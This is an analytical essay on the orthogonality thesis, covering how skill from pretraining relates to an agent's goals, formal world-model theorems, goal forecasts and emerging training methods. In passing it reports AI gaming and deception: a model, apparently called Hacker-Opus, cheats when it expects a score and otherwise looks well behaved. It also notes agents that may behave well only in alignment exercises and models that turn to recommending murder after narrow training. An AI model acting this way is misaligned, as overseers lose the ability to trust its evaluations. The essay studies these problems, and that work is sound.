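But in all these experiments, researchers moved models from one set of values found in human writing to another. Liu and colleagues moved models between the majority opinions of Democrats and Republicans. The villains of emergent misalignment and the paperclip maker are also familiar from human writing. None of these researchers tried to instil a goal that nobody had written about, so we don't know how many more examples that would take.

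Training on human text therefore favours more than the goals humans typically have. Hardly anyone wants to turn the world into paperclips, but many people have described a machine that does, and Bostrom has described one that counts sand. The text makes familiar goals more likely, including bad ones, and doesn't ensure that a model will end up with the goals of an ordinary decent person.

There is much less evidence about the goals a model pursues than about the goals it professes. A model may learn from human text to play a character that professes one goal, while RL rewards conduct that serves another. This seems to have happened with Hacker-Opus. To find out whether a model pursues the values it professes, researchers would have to give it chances to act on them when doing so would lower its reward, and see whether it gives up the values or the reward.

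## Does transfer to many tasks show that competence is independent of goals?

Pretrained models readily take on new tasks. This may be evidence that skill is independent of goals, depending on which version of that idea is meant. People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least four different claims.

### Four claims with one name

Bostrom claims only that a capable agent with almost any final goal is possible, not that all goals are equally likely. He writes that an AI whose only goal was to count sand would be easier to create than one with human values.

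Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, separates the claim that capable agents with almost any final goal can exist from the more practical claim that people could build them. He excludes goals that would cripple any agent, such as a wish to be much less efficient, or a goal so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what it was. For other goals, he argues that capable agents can exist and that designers could probably build them, though he grants that he hasn't proved the second claim.

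Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes a strong version of the thesis in which a strange goal doesn't make an agent less efficient, apart from any difficulty in the goal itself. The entry adds that some agent designs may be limited to certain goals. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says the thesis is very likely if it allows an agent with a strange goal to be half as efficient as its rivals, but he finds other readers' 99% confidence far too high.

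Another claim is that a single running agent can switch between goals without retraining. Developers could build one chess program that is excellent at winning and another that is excellent at losing, yet both might be unable to switch goals during a game.

Finally, the other claims don't imply that goals and ability are uncorrelated in the systems people actually build, though the word "orthogonal" suggests this to many readers. If only a few companies could afford the most capable systems, and all of them wanted obedient assistants, capable systems would mostly be obedient even if other goals were just as easy to build in.

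| Claim | What transfer to many tasks adds |
|---|---|
| A capable agent with almost any final goal is possible | Little, because the case for it doesn't depend on how people build AI |
| People could build a capable agent with almost any final goal | Some, because one pretrained model could be the starting point for many agents |
| One running agent can switch between goals | A lot for ordinary tasks, little for final goals |
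| Goals and ability are uncorrelated in the systems people build | Almost nothing |

Transfer provides little evidence about whether competence and goals are correlated, because developers choose the tasks. If one model can write both a lesson and a fraudulent email, the same skill can serve both purposes, but we can't infer from this how often capable systems will have harmful goals. Emergent misalignment suggests that training can link a skill to apparent values.

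The claims also depend on what counts as intelligence. Müller and Cannon argue that the orthogonality thesis requires "instrumental" intelligence, meaning skill at reaching given goals, whereas the standard argument that AI threatens humanity requires "general" intelligence. If general intelligence includes the ability to reconsider one's goals, tests of transfer don't measure it. Arbital, however, argues that definitions make no practical difference, because a machine that could enclose a star to collect its energy would be just as powerful if philosophers didn't call it intelligent.

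### What an agent has to know to reach many goals

One of Armstrong's arguments closely resembles the argument from transfer. Suppose someone built an oracle, a machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A less capable AI with any goal could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to, then choose the option that best served its goal. Together they would form a very capable system with that goal.

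A pretrained model has also learned to predict, but it predicts text. When someone asks a base model about the consequences of an action, it produces what people would probably write about them, which may differ from what would happen. The argument therefore needs evidence that an agent's knowledge of the world would serve any goal.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, provide a formal result of this kind. They proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities. The agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other, and it doesn't choose at random. A goal is a list of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several such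 lists. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal with up to n sub-goals in a row,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

With δ = 0.2, for example, it must succeed at least 80% as often as the best possible agent.

The proof recovers the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. A researcher has the agent step left or right and then press the button 100 times. The agent meets its goal if it steps left and the door opens at most k times, or if it steps right and the door opens more than k times. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so its best first step depends only on which outcome is more likely. A perfect agent steps right when k is 69 or less and left when k is 70 or more. By trying different values of k, the researcher can find where the choice switches and infer that the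 probability is about 0.7. Repeating this for every state and action gives a model of the whole environment.

For a true probability P, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.7, δ is 0.2 and the agent can handle 101 sub-goals in a row, the error is at most about 0.07. With 10,001 sub-goals, it is at most about 0.007. Even an agent that succeeded only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals with 10,001 sub-goals would have to encode the probability to within about 0.02. For a rare event with a P of 0.001, the limit for 101 sub-goals with the original δ is about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so an agent can be competent without knowing how likely the event is.

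Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply to them. But the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The result doesn't extend to agents that only have to meet goals on their next step, because their choices needn't reveal anything about the probabilities.

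Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random. For agents that choose partly at random, the estimates are less accurate and the failure rate δ must be below one half. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

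These theorems are the best formal support for goal-independent competence. The probabilities that an agent must contain describe only what its actions lead to, so the same knowledge could serve any goal in that environment. But the proofs assume an agent that is already competent at many goals, and nobody has shown that a language model meets this condition in the real world, which also keeps changing. The theorems don't apply to an agent with a single fixed goal, which might know only what that goal requires.

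The term "world model" can also mislead. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Finding one of these inside an AI system doesn't show that the system has the probabilities in the theorem. Richens and colleagues add that an agent can reach new goals without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, though it would need this knowledge to adapt to some changes in its environment. They also stress that their proof shows only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

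### Do many tasks amount to many goals?

A model that debugs a program and then plans a wedding may be pursuing the same final goal both times, such as following instructions or getting high ratings. Similarly, an accountant might keep the books of a charity and then a casino, to earn a salary in both cases. If models work like this, transfer shows that they can pursue one final goal through many tasks, but not that they could have other final goals, which is what the orthogonality thesis is about. Today's models may also have no final goals, and then switching tasks wouldn't be a change of final goal either.

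In a thought experiment from Arbital, aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many. They would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for a plan that produced more. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same factual questions, so the same skill should serve it equally well.

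Armstrong makes a similar point about threats. Someone with a gun to their head may work very hard at whatever the attacker demands without becoming any less intelligent. A designer could build both roles into one machine, with a simple routine that checks progress toward the strange goal and punishes the intelligent part whenever it falls short.

These arguments make it plausible that skill carries over from tasks to final goals, but they don't show that developers can give an agent a final goal that lasts. A task ends when the user asks for something else, whereas an agent with a final goal has to keep pursuing it as it learns and perhaps as it modifies itself. According to Arbital, Christiano takes seriously the possibility that only some goals would remain stable in a powerful system. For example, training may only be able to supervise goals that concern the agent's own inputs. An AI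 trained to make paperclips might then want a high reading on the paperclip counter.

Pretraining also suits some goals better than others, because it favours knowledge that helps to predict the data, as it did in the network trained on planetary orbits. A language model is likely to be most useful for goals that people pursue and write about. For example, an agent with the goal of counting the sand on a beach could draw on plenty of text about surveying and statistics, but it would find much less to help it preserve the exact pattern of ripples in the sand.

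Even so, most of the work toward a strange goal may be ordinary. The agent protecting the ripples would need money, equipment and permission to close the beach, and human text covers all of these. Arbital argues that a paperclip maximiser would do science whenever it could see that science would lead to more paperclips, in reply to critics who sometimes suggest that its lack of curiosity would make it a poor scientist. An agent with a strange goal would then be at a disadvantage only in the steps that no other goal requires. How much that disadvantage matters depends on the goal, and nobody has measured it.

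### What flexibility costs

Keeping knowledge fully separate from goals takes a lot of resources, so efficient agents often don't do it. Suppose a courier robot does keep them separate, with a map of a town, a planner and a reward that specifies the destination. If its owner changes the destination from the hospital to the school, the planner uses the same map to find a new route.

Another robot has practised only trips to the hospital. It has learned a policy, in this case a direct rule for which way to turn at each junction. It reacts quickly because it no longer has to compare routes. But when its owner changes the reward, it keeps driving to the hospital until it gets more training. It may never have learned the streets around the school, since learning them earned it no reward.

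A robot can also have a perfect map and still depend on its old goal. Many systems learn a value for each situation, which estimates the future reward they can expect from it. If the robot learned these values for trips to the hospital, they will misdirect it when it has to go to the school.

Planning takes much more computation than following a policy. With three possible turns at each junction, a robot that compared every route of 15 turns would have to check about 14 million of them, while the robot with a policy would make 15 quick decisions. Better planning methods skip most of these comparisons, but planning afresh at every step still takes a lot of computation in a complicated world. An agent could therefore have a world model of the kind in the theorem and still lack the time to plan with it. A fully flexible agent would also have to keep information that it doesn't need for its present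 goal, in case it needs it for another goal later.

Language models fall between the two robots. Pretraining makes them store a great deal of information that no single task requires, and models that reason in writing can do some planning as they go. But RL builds habits that suit the training tasks, as it did in the experiment with logic circuits.

This loss of efficiency is a serious objection to the idea that one running agent could take up any goal and pursue it just as efficiently. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that people could build a capable agent for any goal, because training can produce efficient habits for strange goals too. But the developer would have to pay for that training, and could make less use of the habits existing models have already learned for common goals.

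### Can general ability go with a narrow goal?

*The orthogonality question is an engineering question*, an online essay, proposes choosing a goal and asking whether developers could realistically create a general intelligence that has it, and argues that the evidence so far points to "no". Protein-folding models and chess engines can do only the tasks they were built for. Training models to predict language has produced more general ability than most other training objectives, but the essay describes even that ability as uneven.

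These specialised systems, however, lack varied experience. A chess engine encounters only chess, and giving it the goal of losing would not make it more general. Next-token prediction is also a narrow objective, but the training data are broad. Developers can give a model general ability first and a narrow goal afterwards, much as they now steer models to tasks. Specialised systems are therefore good evidence that an agent trained from scratch on a narrow goal in a small world will not become general, but weak evidence that a pretrained model cannot stay general when given such a goal.

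Some writers argue that natural selection would work against narrow goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible. But it predicts that when agents compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence itself will tend to defeat those with fixed, narrow goals. A paperclip is a human-scale idea, so an agent whose understanding of physics keeps changing would have to keep translating it into new terms, and rivals that didn't have to do this would have an advantage. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, another online essay, compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point.

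The size of this burden is unknown, and it could be tiny compared with the rest of the agent's thinking. A paperclip maximiser could also pursue the same intermediate goals as its rivals, and it would have a reason to protect its final goal, since a version of itself with a different final goal would make fewer paperclips. One commenter on the April essay points to ants as a sign that selection doesn't always favour intelligence. The essay concedes that an agent with a narrow goal might defeat all its rivals before selection could remove it.

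Competition could also lead an agent to change its own goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AI that promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, rewarding her no longer serves the AI's goal, so she has no reason to trust the promise. If the AI can change its goal, in a way she can see, to include keeping its word, Alice will cooperate, and the AI will do better even by its old goal.

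Miller and colleagues think the full thesis holds for an AI far more powerful than everyone around it. They expect an AI among many equally powerful rivals to give up almost all of its original goal to survive. In the example with Alice, the AI changes its goal because it is competent enough to see the advantage. Such cases cast more doubt on how long a goal would last than on how skilfully an agent could pursue it in the meantime.

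Transfer experiments can't show what long competition between AI systems would lead to. At present, developers and customers decide which models stay in use, and they mostly select for usefulness. This selection could easily make goals and ability correlated in practice, even if other combinations are possible.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence can't work without values. Evolution has given animals a sense of taste that makes them spit out a bitter berry without considering every possible result of eating it. Without such filters, an agent would have far too many possibilities to consider. A game of chess with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways. Heylighen argues that language models get their filters from human writing, which contains values as well as knowledge. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis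 doesn't apply to them, and that a model designing a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material.

Chess is an awkward example for this argument, because programs with the single fixed goal of winning play it far better than people do. Like people, these programs don't examine every possible game. They learn in training which positions are promising for their goal, so an agent with a strange goal could also learn its own filters, at least where it can practise. The prediction about the factory is also too strong. Human writing is full of cruelty, and training on insecure code was enough to make some models recommend murder.

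Heylighen's argument is more convincing as an account of where a language model's sense of relevance comes from. If that sense comes from people, an agent with a strange goal might overlook things that matter only for that goal, and would have to discover them through experience. *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis* makes a related distinction, accepting that facts alone don't determine an agent's final goal but doubting that we can infer much from this about how the agent would pursue it.

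### How much of the argument from transfer survives?

Present systems only partly fit the premise that most competence comes from a training stage with no particular downstream goal. RL builds many of the procedures needed for long tasks, and pretraining itself favours some goals over others.

The premise that a little steering can direct this competence to very different objectives is better supported. It holds for a huge range of tasks, including some that no developer planned for. But people understand almost all of those tasks and might want them done, so the evidence is much weaker for objectives that people hardly ever have.

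The extension from tasks to final goals still rests mostly on argument. The paperclip example gives a good reason to think that an agent could use the same skill for a final goal as for a task. But success at steering models to tasks is little evidence of whether developers could install an arbitrary final goal and make it last.

Skill learned from human text probably doesn't serve every final goal equally well. It is more plausible that most of the skill is useful for most goals, because different goals require many of the same intermediate steps. For present systems, this weaker claim supports a warning that a capable model could be dangerous with a bad goal, particularly a familiar one such as money or power, but it doesn't support treating the model's competence as equally available for any goal. The warning applies to future agents only if they too acquire broad skill before their goals,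 since an agent trained on one goal from the start might learn little that was useful for another.

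## Will future agents still be pretrained first and steered afterwards?

The argument from transfer assumes that future agents, like present models, will acquire broad skill before anyone gives them a goal. The leading language models still start by predicting text, but developers are changing the training that comes after, and some researchers want to replace text prediction as the first step too. Some, but not all, of the new methods would still teach broad skill before giving the agent a goal.

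### More reinforcement learning on the same foundation

The smallest change is to keep pretraining first and add much more RL, as xAI did with Grok 4. The earlier training still seems necessary. *PRISM* (2026) took models from six families through mid-training and then RL, which raised their average score on six benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Mid-training contributed 14 to 18 points and RL 8 to 12. Without mid-training, RL achieved much less, and most models still scored close to zero on AIME problems.

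An agent built this way would get much of its competence from prediction, but heavy RL might make its goals harder to set. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay from late 2024, argues that models trained only to imitate human text have little reason to plan ahead or to exceed human ability. RL rewards both, and it rewards results even when the written reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached them.

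In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) tried to list the goals that could result. The forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, and concerns an imagined system called Agent-3. Its developers keep retraining an old model on games, coding problems, office work and records of AI research. Their written specification of how it should behave is relevant to only a small part of the training. Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. Several goals can do so at once, so the estimates can add up to more than 100%.

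| What the agent pursues | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The goals in the written specification | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended, even against the specification | 15% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 40% | 70% |
| Reward, or whatever would have earned it | 5% | 50% |
| Things that went along with reward in training, such as resources | 50% | 80% |
| Something else, such as a role learned from science fiction | 50% | 90% |

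Training might make reward an agent's goal, because an agent with any other goal would sometimes give up reward, and training would correct it each time. Kokotajlo replies that such conflicts may be rare and that training ends after a limited number of steps. People also learn partly from an internal reward system, but few care only about triggering it. All three forecasters thought it at least 80% likely that the agent would pursue different goals in different circumstances. Hacker-Opus later fitted that description, because it cheated when it expected a score and appeared well behaved otherwise.

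One experiment in the forecast bears directly on whether an agent's skill can be separated from its goal. A small network learned by RL to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay near the top right corner. When researchers moved the cheese, the network went past it to the corner. It could still find its way through a maze, but it used that skill for a goal nobody had chosen. So skill can survive a change in what counts as success even when an agent has learned everything through RL, but the experiment doesn't show that developers can choose the agent's goal.

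In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Brown presented Stephen McAleer's case that steering will come to require much more compute. McAleer worries that developers will run a huge amount of RL and then add a little alignment training at the end. A capable agent might learn to tell the alignment exercises from its other work and behave well only in the exercises. McAleer would therefore train for alignment throughout RL, on a comparable scale. For example, one model could learn to detect cheating while another searches for answers that fool it. This requires cases where developers know for certain which answers are cheats, and the detector's skill would have to carry over to cases where they don't.

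Brown disagrees with some of this, suggesting that heavy RL may only amplify familiar problems such as reward hacking, and that a weaker model may be able to monitor a stronger one because checking work is easier than doing it. But both researchers think a small amount of alignment training at the end won't be enough. If they are right, a few examples could still direct an agent to a new task, but giving it a dependable disposition might take a large share of the training budget.

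### Mixing prediction and reward

Pretraining and RL look like different kinds of learning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, published in October 2026, shows that RL can take the same form as prediction. Let p(x) be the probability that the model solves problem x, and π(y | x) the probability that it writes answer y. Then

∇ log p(x) = average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the model's successful answers

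where ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The right-hand side is what ordinary prediction training would do if those answers were part of the training text. A model can therefore improve its success rate by learning to predict its own successes.

In practice, the model writes several answers to each problem. Each correct answer gets a weight of 1/p̂, where p̂ is the share of answers that are correct, and each wrong one gets zero. If two of 16 answers are correct, each gets a weight of 8, and if eight are correct, each gets a weight of 2. The total is 16 in both cases, so a problem the model rarely solves has as much influence as one it often solves. Under the usual RL objective, which maximises average reward, the problem with two correct answers would have a quarter as much influence as the one with eight.

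Giving wrong answers zero weight in training may limit how much a model improves. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' letter puzzles, a model that copied only its successes stopped improving early.

With a single loss, developers can train on one stream that mixes web text, worked solutions and the model's own successful attempts, and they can change the proportions during training. Conventional training is the special case in which the stream switches abruptly from one source to the next.

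The researchers tested this on a model with 124 million weights, trained from scratch. Its training consisted of 20 billion tokens of text, 510 million tokens of worked reasoning puzzles, and RL on new combinations of the same reasoning steps. The staged versions went through these in that order. The unified versions mixed the worked puzzles into the last part of pretraining and, in most cases, into RL. After the same number of RL updates, the best unified versions solved more puzzles than the best staged ones, including puzzles larger than any in training.

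At equal total compute, the result was less one-sided. On puzzles of the sizes used in RL, unified training was more accurate at the smallest and largest budgets, and staged training was more accurate in between. On puzzles larger than those, unified training was more accurate at almost every budget. However, the researchers had more chances to find a good unified recipe, because they varied the mixture both before and during RL but tried only six staged versions.

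In a second experiment, researchers mixed general material into RL on mathematics for a model with 760 million weights. This hardly changed the model's accuracy at maths and made it worse at coding. But when they then gave every version the same RL on coding, all the mixed versions ended up better at coding than the staged one. Mixing apparently left the model better able to learn something new, which is useful to a developer who expects to change its task.

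These runs still began with billions of tokens of plain text before the model earned any reward. When the researchers kept adding that text during RL, performance on the puzzles usually fell. They expect that adapting a finished model to a new task will still take a separate stage. The work shows that one algorithm can do everything, but not that developers should introduce their goals at the start.

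Other researchers have tried using RL in pretraining. In Microsoft's *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, a model reasons in writing before guessing the next token of a text, and gets a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. On hard-to-predict tokens, the trained model's accuracy was 23.8%, compared with 20.4% for the starting model using ordinary prediction. However, the experiment started with a 14-billion-weight model that had already been pretrained and had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, and the new training used only 4,428 competition problems with their solutions.

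Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, started from base models and gave a graded reward:

r = log P(next token | text, thought) − log P₀(next token | text)

P is the probability the model gives the right token after writing a short thought. P₀ is the probability that a slightly older average of the same model gives that token without a thought. If the thought raises the probability from 20% to 40%, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69, and if it lowers it to 10%, the reward is −0.69. Nobody has to check an answer, so the method works on any text.

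A Qwen base model with 1.7 billion weights averaged 30.3% on a set of maths and science tests. Ordinary further pretraining raised that to 30.9%, and RLP on the same tokens raised it to 36.0%. After identical post-training, the two further-trained versions scored 39.9% and 42.5%, so about half of RLP's advantage remained. On a model with 12 billion weights, RLP added 18.5 points before post-training but led by less than three points afterwards. Post-training would evidently have produced much of RLP's early gain anyway.

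*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) does something similar with whole passages, rewarding a model for using reasoning to predict the next segment. In all three methods the reward comes from the text, and the model still learns only to predict. The methods make the first stage more complex but don't give it a downstream goal, so they do not weaken the argument from transfer.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) uses a finished model to judge the continuations that a new model writes during pretraining, scoring their quality, safety and factual accuracy. The finished model can also rewrite the training text. The new model therefore learns what text is likely and what its developers want at the same time. Bansal and colleagues combined the two kinds of learning even more closely, averaging the weight changes from RL and from SFT on worked solutions at every step. From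 every checkpoint they tried, this gave a higher pass@32 on school maths than SFT followed by RL. If such results hold for large models, developers will have a practical reason to stop separating the stages, whether or not this keeps skill and goals separate.

### Learning from experience instead of human text

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first imitated human games and then improved by playing. Its successor AlphaZero, from 2017, skipped the imitation. It started with random weights and the rules of the game. For each position, its network gives every move a probability p and estimates the final result, v. A search program uses both to look several moves ahead, which produces a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z, training reduces

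(z − v)² − Σ π(move) · log p(move)

along with a small penalty on large weights. The network thus learns to predict who will win and which moves the search will favour. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network something better to learn from.

Almost everything AlphaZero learns in this way concerns winning, so little besides the rules would help it if someone asked it to lose.

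David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own interaction with the world. The reward would come from measured consequences, and the user's request would determine which measurements count. If the user wants to get fitter, for example, the reward could depend on their heart rate and sleep. One agent could therefore practise many goals. An agent trained this way might separate skill from goals much better than AlphaZero does, because only general knowledge would help with every goal.

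Shen and colleagues point out that learning from experience alone isn't yet practical for language, because a model with random weights almost never earns a reward. If it picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would write a particular five-token answer once in 10²⁵ tries. Random chess games, by contrast, sometimes end in checkmate, so AlphaZero could start learning from random play.

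Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, nevertheless plans to do without human examples. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* (Huang and Lin) describes a "superlearner" that would use no pretraining or imitation, and would discover everything from motor skills to science by acting in a world built to teach it. Huang and Lin are investors in the company, which has announced no technical results so far, so this is a statement of ambition. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and that three of the people it has since hired worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top human players at the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, because random play teaches very little in such a complicated game.

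*Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen to start Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed sound less opposed to pretraining than Ineffable is. Javed says developers can do as much pretraining as they like, provided the model keeps learning afterwards. Sutton expects people to copy an experienced agent and let the copy keep learning, which would be cheaper than training each agent from the internet again. The copy would presumably start with the old agent's habits and goals as well as its skills.

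The two companies also seem to disagree about simulated worlds. Ineffable's agent would learn in a simulated world built by people. Sutton and Javed think any such world will be tiny compared with the real one, and that people will always have to find and fix its faults. They would rather have the agent learn its own simulator, which it could correct when its predictions failed. They aim to build a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current memory chips and hopes it will be feasible in five to ten years.

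If either company succeeds, its agents may not have a range of human characters for training to select a persona from. Their goals would then depend much more on the rewards and on accidents of training, as in the cheese example.

### A world model with a replaceable cost

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, proposed in 2022 to build the separation into the machine. One module, the world model M, learns to predict how each action will change the situation. Another, the cost module C, scores how bad a situation is. To act, the system searches for actions a₁, a₂, …, a_T that minimise

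C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where sₜ = M(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the predicted situation after step t. Designers write part of the cost by hand. A learned part, the critic, estimates the cost that will arise after the plan's last step.

Suppose a robot can fetch a cup by a path that takes four seconds and passes close to a child, or by one that takes seven seconds and doesn't. If each second adds 1 penalty point and passing close to a person adds 10, the paths total 14 and 7, and the robot takes the slower one. If a designer removes the penalty for passing close to a person, the totals become 4 and 7, and the robot takes the faster one. It uses the same knowledge of the room and the same search in both cases.

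The robot controller that Assran and colleagues built on V-JEPA 2 works roughly this way, minimizing the distance from the goal picture. LeCun has since left Meta and founded the company AMI Labs to develop systems with world models.

However, an agent's knowledge can still depend on its goal when the two are in separate modules. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned a model of each game it played and used it to plan, but the model was trained only to predict rewards, results and good moves, so it could leave out anything that didn't affect the score. V-JEPA 2 learned its features from video without rewards, which makes them more widely useful, but a cost function can penalise only what those features represent. The critic also depends on the goal, like the courier robot's learned values, so designers have to retrain it if they change the hand-written cost.

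The demonstrations so far cover short tasks such as picking up an object. Longer tasks call for planning with abstractions. Someone planning a flight to another city, for example, thinks about tickets and airports and leaves the muscle movements for later. MuZero and the robot arm learn a model of the world and plan with it, contrary to Sutton's claim in the Oak Lab interview that no existing system does. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is harder to dispute. Until one does, planning with a learned model will separate skill from goals most cleanly only in agents with modest skill.

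### Models that keep learning after release

Most models' weights stop changing when their developers release them, but Cursor's models are an exception. Javed describes how the company collects data from the many people who use Tab, its code-completion tool, and then updates the model on the whole batch. Javed believes Cursor trains Composer on its users' work in the same way.

Suppose a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and loses 0.25 if the programmer rejects it, while making no suggestion earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

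0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model will then learn to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Each update improves its judgement of which code fits and also changes how often it interrupts. Programmers may also accept code that looks right but fails a week later, so the model could drift toward code that looks right, whether or not it works.

Javed objects that training in batches teaches everyone's model the same things, when a user may want to teach a private copy something specific. But training on one person's examples tends to overwrite what the model already knows. Sutton thinks the right algorithm can prevent this. Each weight would have its own learned step size, so most weights would barely change, and the network would keep adding units with random weights that it could use for new learning. According to Javed, developers couldn't add this to an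 existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else.

After its first few updates, such a model would still resemble today's models, with broad skills from pretraining and small changes on top. After years of use, two copies might have different skills and goals, and the results of tests developers ran before release would no longer be accurate for either copy.

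### What would show that the separation is fading?

The methods differ most in what it would take to give a finished agent a new final goal. The last column of this table is a judgement based on the methods' designs, because nobody has run an experiment comparing them on this.

| Way of building the agent | When reward enters | What a new final goal would probably require |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, then heavy RL | After broad skill | More RL, perhaps a great deal |
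| Prediction and reward in one stream | At any point, possibly from the start | A new mixture, and a new run if the old goal shaped the early training |
| Experience alone | From the start | Extensive retraining, unless the agent had practised many goals |
| World model and cost module | When the agent plans | A new cost function and a retrained critic |
| Learning after release | Throughout use | Different feedback, and time to unlearn the old habits |

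Researchers could replace these judgements with a measurement. They would train an agent for one goal, retrain it for an unrelated one until it matched a specialist, and calculate

share reused = 1 − (compute for the switch) / (compute to train the specialist from scratch)

If the specialist took 100 units of compute and the switch took 3, the agent would have reused 97% of its training. If the switch took 60, it would have reused 40%. If the share of training reused fell from one generation of agents to the next, that would be direct evidence that skill was becoming tied to goals.

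Some signs of a change would be visible without this experiment. In the chess models of Shen and colleagues, pretraining loss predicted almost perfectly which models would be best after RL. If that prediction began to fail under heavy RL, pretraining would no longer be setting the limits. A system that learned to write software or hold a conversation from experience alone would show that agents can acquire such skills without pretraining on human text. And if developers who now build many products on one base model began training each agent from scratch, it would probably be because sharing a base model no longer saved them much.
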